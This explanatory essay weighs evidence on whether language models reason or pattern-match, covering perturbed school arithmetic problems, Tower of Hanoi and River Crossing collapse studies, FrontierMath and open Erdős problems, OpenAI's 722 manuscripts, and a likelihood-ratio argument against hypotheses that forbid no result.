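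They also made some problems harder. One problem is to find the cost of a phone call whose price per minute drops after ten minutes. The harder version adds a second price drop and a discount for bills over $10. In other problems, they added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

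| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that these models probably don't reason logically but try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. Part of their evidence was that scores varied between sets of questions that differed only in names and numbers. Gemma2-9B's best set of 100 questions beat its worst by more than 12 points. This variation is weak evidence, because a model with a constant 79% chance of solving each question would typically show a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 such sets.

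The drop from the original questions to the new versions is also uncertain. A score of 88 out of 100 has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so another model's fall from 88.0% to 82.1% could easily be chance. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues criticized the paper's statistics in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). Mirzadeh and colleagues don't adopt Ivanova's group's assumptions, but they accept that the results are not statistically significant under them.

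The last two columns are much stronger evidence. Chance can't explain a fall from 80.7% to 18.0%, and neither can harder arithmetic, because the added statement requires no calculation.

### Four hypotheses under one name

The most restrictive version of the pattern-matching claim is verbatim recall, in which a model repeats answers from its training text. If this were true, a model could only by luck correctly answer a question whose answer was not in that text. GPT-4o's score of 94.9% on problems with new numbers was already strong evidence against verbatim recall for school arithmetic.

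Under the second version, a model recognizes a familiar type of problem and fills in a learned template. Such a model could handle new names and numbers but could not reliably solve problems whose structure had changed. The kiwi mistake fits this version, because many school problems mention a few unusual items that the pupil is meant to subtract. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says, "that boy is my son!" Models gave the usual answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, even in a version where the mother had died.

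The template hypothesis fits o1-preview's results poorly, since the model solved 94.0% of the problems with two added clauses. Its defenders could reply that the model had learned templates for those problems too, but this would make their theory longer. They would also have to decide in advance how different a problem must be to no longer fit a template. Grzankowski and colleagues call this a murky question that skeptics should ideally be able to answer.

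The third version is that a model recombines steps it has learned, such as doubling a number or applying a known theorem. Such a model could solve problems with new structures, but it could not produce solutions that need a step absent from the training data. This may still count as reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and a model that combines familiar steps to solve a new problem would meet that definition.

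The fourth version is that whatever a model does is pattern matching, because everything it learned came from patterns in data. This forbids nothing.

The mechanisms called "pattern matching" become steadily more sophisticated from recall to recombination, though the phrase is equally short for each. A skeptic who first proposes templates, then recombination after a model succeeds, has therefore replaced one mechanism with a more sophisticated one under the same name.

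### Puzzles that get longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles of adjustable length. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

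Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to about zero with more. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Claude failed this puzzle with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Even giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

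Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month that the experiments were at fault. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the researchers had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also estimated that each listed move takes about ten tokens, so the models would run out of space at 12 or 13 disks. One model had written that it was stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. When he asked models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for firm figures.

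Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks. Their main result still held, because an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255. The researchers also pointed out that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. If so, even verbatim recall could explain Lawsen's result.

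Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tested the output-limit explanation more directly. They let a model make one move at a time and see the new position before choosing the next. This did not delay the collapse, so the length of a single answer can't have been the only cause.

A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of ability, however. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time. If it had the same independent chance p of getting each move right, then

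p²⁵⁵ = 0.182, so p = 0.993.

With the same p, it would solve nine disks about 3% of the time and ten disks about 0.1% of the time. An error rate below 1% per move is enough to produce the collapse.

A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because the first mistake should then come after about the same number of moves for any tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

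Later systems have done much better with outside help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system built from language models solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that two frontier models still collapsed on problems with many steps when they had no tools, but did much better when they could write and run code.

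These failures are weaker evidence for pattern matching than they first appear, since any mechanism that sometimes makes mistakes will make one in a long enough list of moves. Stronger evidence is that Claude could make 31 correct moves in one puzzle but not 11 in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that this is because larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. The template hypothesis would predict worse performance on rarer puzzles, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the results. A fairer test would compare a well-known puzzle with a newly invented one that has the same number of moves and the same choices at each move.

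### Problems without a published answer

Research mathematics can cleanly test for verbatim recall only if the answer isn't already in print. In 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Retrieval was the right explanation in this case, because the model had found the solutions in existing papers, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

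FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI, uses problems that are not public. OpenAI funded it and had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, the hardest level, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. If OpenAI's models had been recalling leaked answers, they should have done better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 OpenAI had never seen. The difference could be chance, but it is the opposite of what recall would produce. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems across two runs, and five of them were among those Epoch had withheld.

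OpenAI has since claimed 98% for its newer model in *GPT-6 Astra*, and the tracking site LLM Reference lists 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol from Epoch's own run on a second version of the problem set. Verbatim recall or a small stock of templates is unlikely to explain these results. Recombination could still explain them, especially since Epoch let models look up mathematical papers in some of its tests.

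Epoch also collects unsolved problems. According to AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*, GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve one of them. The problem is about hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, confirmed the solution.

Most open problems remain much harder for these models. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%).

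### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The claimed results include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

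OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

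| Result | Who checked it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro: 38% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch AI ran the test |
| GPT-6 Astra: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | OpenAI reports this figure |
| GPT-6.1 Sol: 100% on the second version of Tier 4 | Epoch AI ran the test, according to LLM Reference |
| GPT-5.4 Pro: an open hypergraph problem | The mathematician who contributed it |
| GPT-6 Astra: 3% of 68 open Erdős problems | Lean checks the proofs |
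| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results, but no general independent review |

A proof can pass in Lean without solving the problem people care about, because the formal statement may not match that problem. Someone who knows the field has to compare the two.

If even a modest share of the manuscripts hold up, and the solutions weren't already available to the model, they will be strong evidence against verbatim recall and template filling. The second condition is in dispute for a related result. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid motion. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

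Experts could also use the manuscripts to test recombination, by reading a correct proof and deciding whether every step has a precedent in earlier work. This will be difficult if they can't follow the proofs. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. Even if every step did have a precedent, the same is probably true of many proofs by people.

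### The cost of forbidding nothing

A hypothesis that forbids some results can gain a lot of support when they don't occur. Suppose researchers alter ten problems that a model could solve in their original form. A template hypothesis gives the model a 0.9 chance of failing each altered problem. A flexible hypothesis, which can explain success as easily as failure, gives it a 0.5 chance. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the ten results as independent.)

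If the model fails a given nine problems and solves the tenth, the probabilities of that result under the template and flexible hypotheses are

0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.0387 and 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098.

The template hypothesis gains by about 40 to 1. If the model instead solves a given nine and fails the tenth, the probabilities are

0.1⁹ × 0.9 = 0.0000000009 and 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098,

and the template hypothesis loses by about a million to 1.

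The flexible hypothesis gives every possible sequence of results the same probability, 1 in 1,024, so it can gain support only when a rival hypothesis predicts the actual results badly.

Each failure multiplies the odds in favor of the template hypothesis by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each success multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. One success therefore cancels almost three failures, and the template hypothesis becomes more likely only if the model fails at least eight of the ten problems.

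The same invented rates give opposite results for two models from the kiwi experiment. Phi-3-mini solved 18.0% of the problems with an irrelevant statement, or about two in ten, which favors the template hypothesis by about 4 to 1. The model o1-preview solved about eight in ten, which counts against the hypothesis by about 120,000 to 1. Template filling may therefore explain one model well and another badly.

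Giving the flexible hypothesis a rate of 0.5 is generous, because people who say that everything is pattern matching don't usually state any rate. They can wait for the results and then say that a pattern matcher would fail 90% of the time, or 10%, which is accommodation with the failure rate as an adjustable parameter. A fair way to score this hypothesis is to treat every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test. The probability of getting those particular nine failures and no others is then 1/110, or 0.0091. The template hypothesis still wins by about 4 to 1, because it specified the right rate in advance.

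The calculation also needs all the results, including the failures. OpenAI's 372 groups of results should be judged against the roughly 4,000 problems it gave the model, though most of those were presumably hard for anyone. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems its model could not solve, which would let skeptics test predictions about where it fails.

### When understanding is a superfluous explanation

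Skeptics often argue that we need not suppose a model understands anything, because its training or its arithmetic already explains what it does. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this follows only if the skeptic's explanation is better than the one that appeals to understanding, and the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other.

The first condition often fails. Signals from a woman's brain to her arm explain why she reaches for a cup, but they don't show that she didn't want coffee. Someone who argues that a model doesn't understand because it only multiplies matrices must either accept the same argument about people and their neurons or explain why it applies only to models. Grzankowski and colleagues do allow that some explanations compete. For example, a model's training on people's descriptions of their feelings plausibly explains why it produces similar descriptions,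 without any need for it to feel anything.

On the second condition, Grzankowski and colleagues point out that simplicity favors one explanation over another only if the two are otherwise equally good. Skeptics usually claim that their explanation is simpler because it posits no mental states. But "it learned patterns from its training data" fits both a model that passes a false-belief test and one that fails it, so it predicts neither result. Chomsky made much the same complaint about Skinner's explanations of speech. "It can track beliefs" implies that the model should also pass other tests of the same ability, so it could turn out to be wrong.

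Skeptics can best reply that specific versions of the pattern-matching hypothesis make predictions. Ullman altered stories to test the prediction that small changes would make a model fail, and McCoy's team predicted which sentence pairs would mislead BERT. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that such predictions come from the hypothesis that the pattern matching is superficial, not from the facts about training, which are equally compatible with a general ability.

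They are right about where the predictions come from, but their answer leaves the skeptic with a strong position. A hypothesis about templates or shortcuts can compete with understanding as an explanation, and it can be the better one when it correctly predicts a model's mistakes. But its success with one model and task doesn't carry over to every other. For example, evidence that Phi-3-mini filled in templates in 2024 is not evidence that a model solving an open problem in 2026 does the same.

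### Understanding that never shows

People who think that models understand can also protect their view from every result. If a model passes a test, they say it understands, and if it fails, they say something about its performance hid its competence. The arithmetic is the same with success and failure exchanged. Suppose one hypothesis gives a model a 0.9 chance of solving each altered problem, and another makes every pattern of results equally likely. The first is favored by about 40 to 1 if the model solves a given nine of ten and fails the other, and disfavored by about a million to 1 if it fails a given nine and solves the other. People who excuse every failure avoid that loss, but they also can't count successes as evidence for their view.

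The excuse can be tested once someone names the obstacle. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", and Grzankowski and colleagues attribute this to tokens. The model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to its letters. If that is the obstacle, the model should do better with spaces between the letters. Lawsen attributed the Tower of Hanoi failures to the length of the answers, but Su and colleagues' move-by-move test counts against that explanation.

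Before asking models a question, Mirzadeh and colleagues showed them eight other problems that each contained an irrelevant statement, with worked solutions that ignored it. Llama3-8B did no better than before, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. This is evidence against the idea that Llama3-8B understood the kiwi problem but didn't realize that a word problem might contain a useless remark. Anyone who still thinks these two models understood the problem has to name a different obstacle and say what would remove it.
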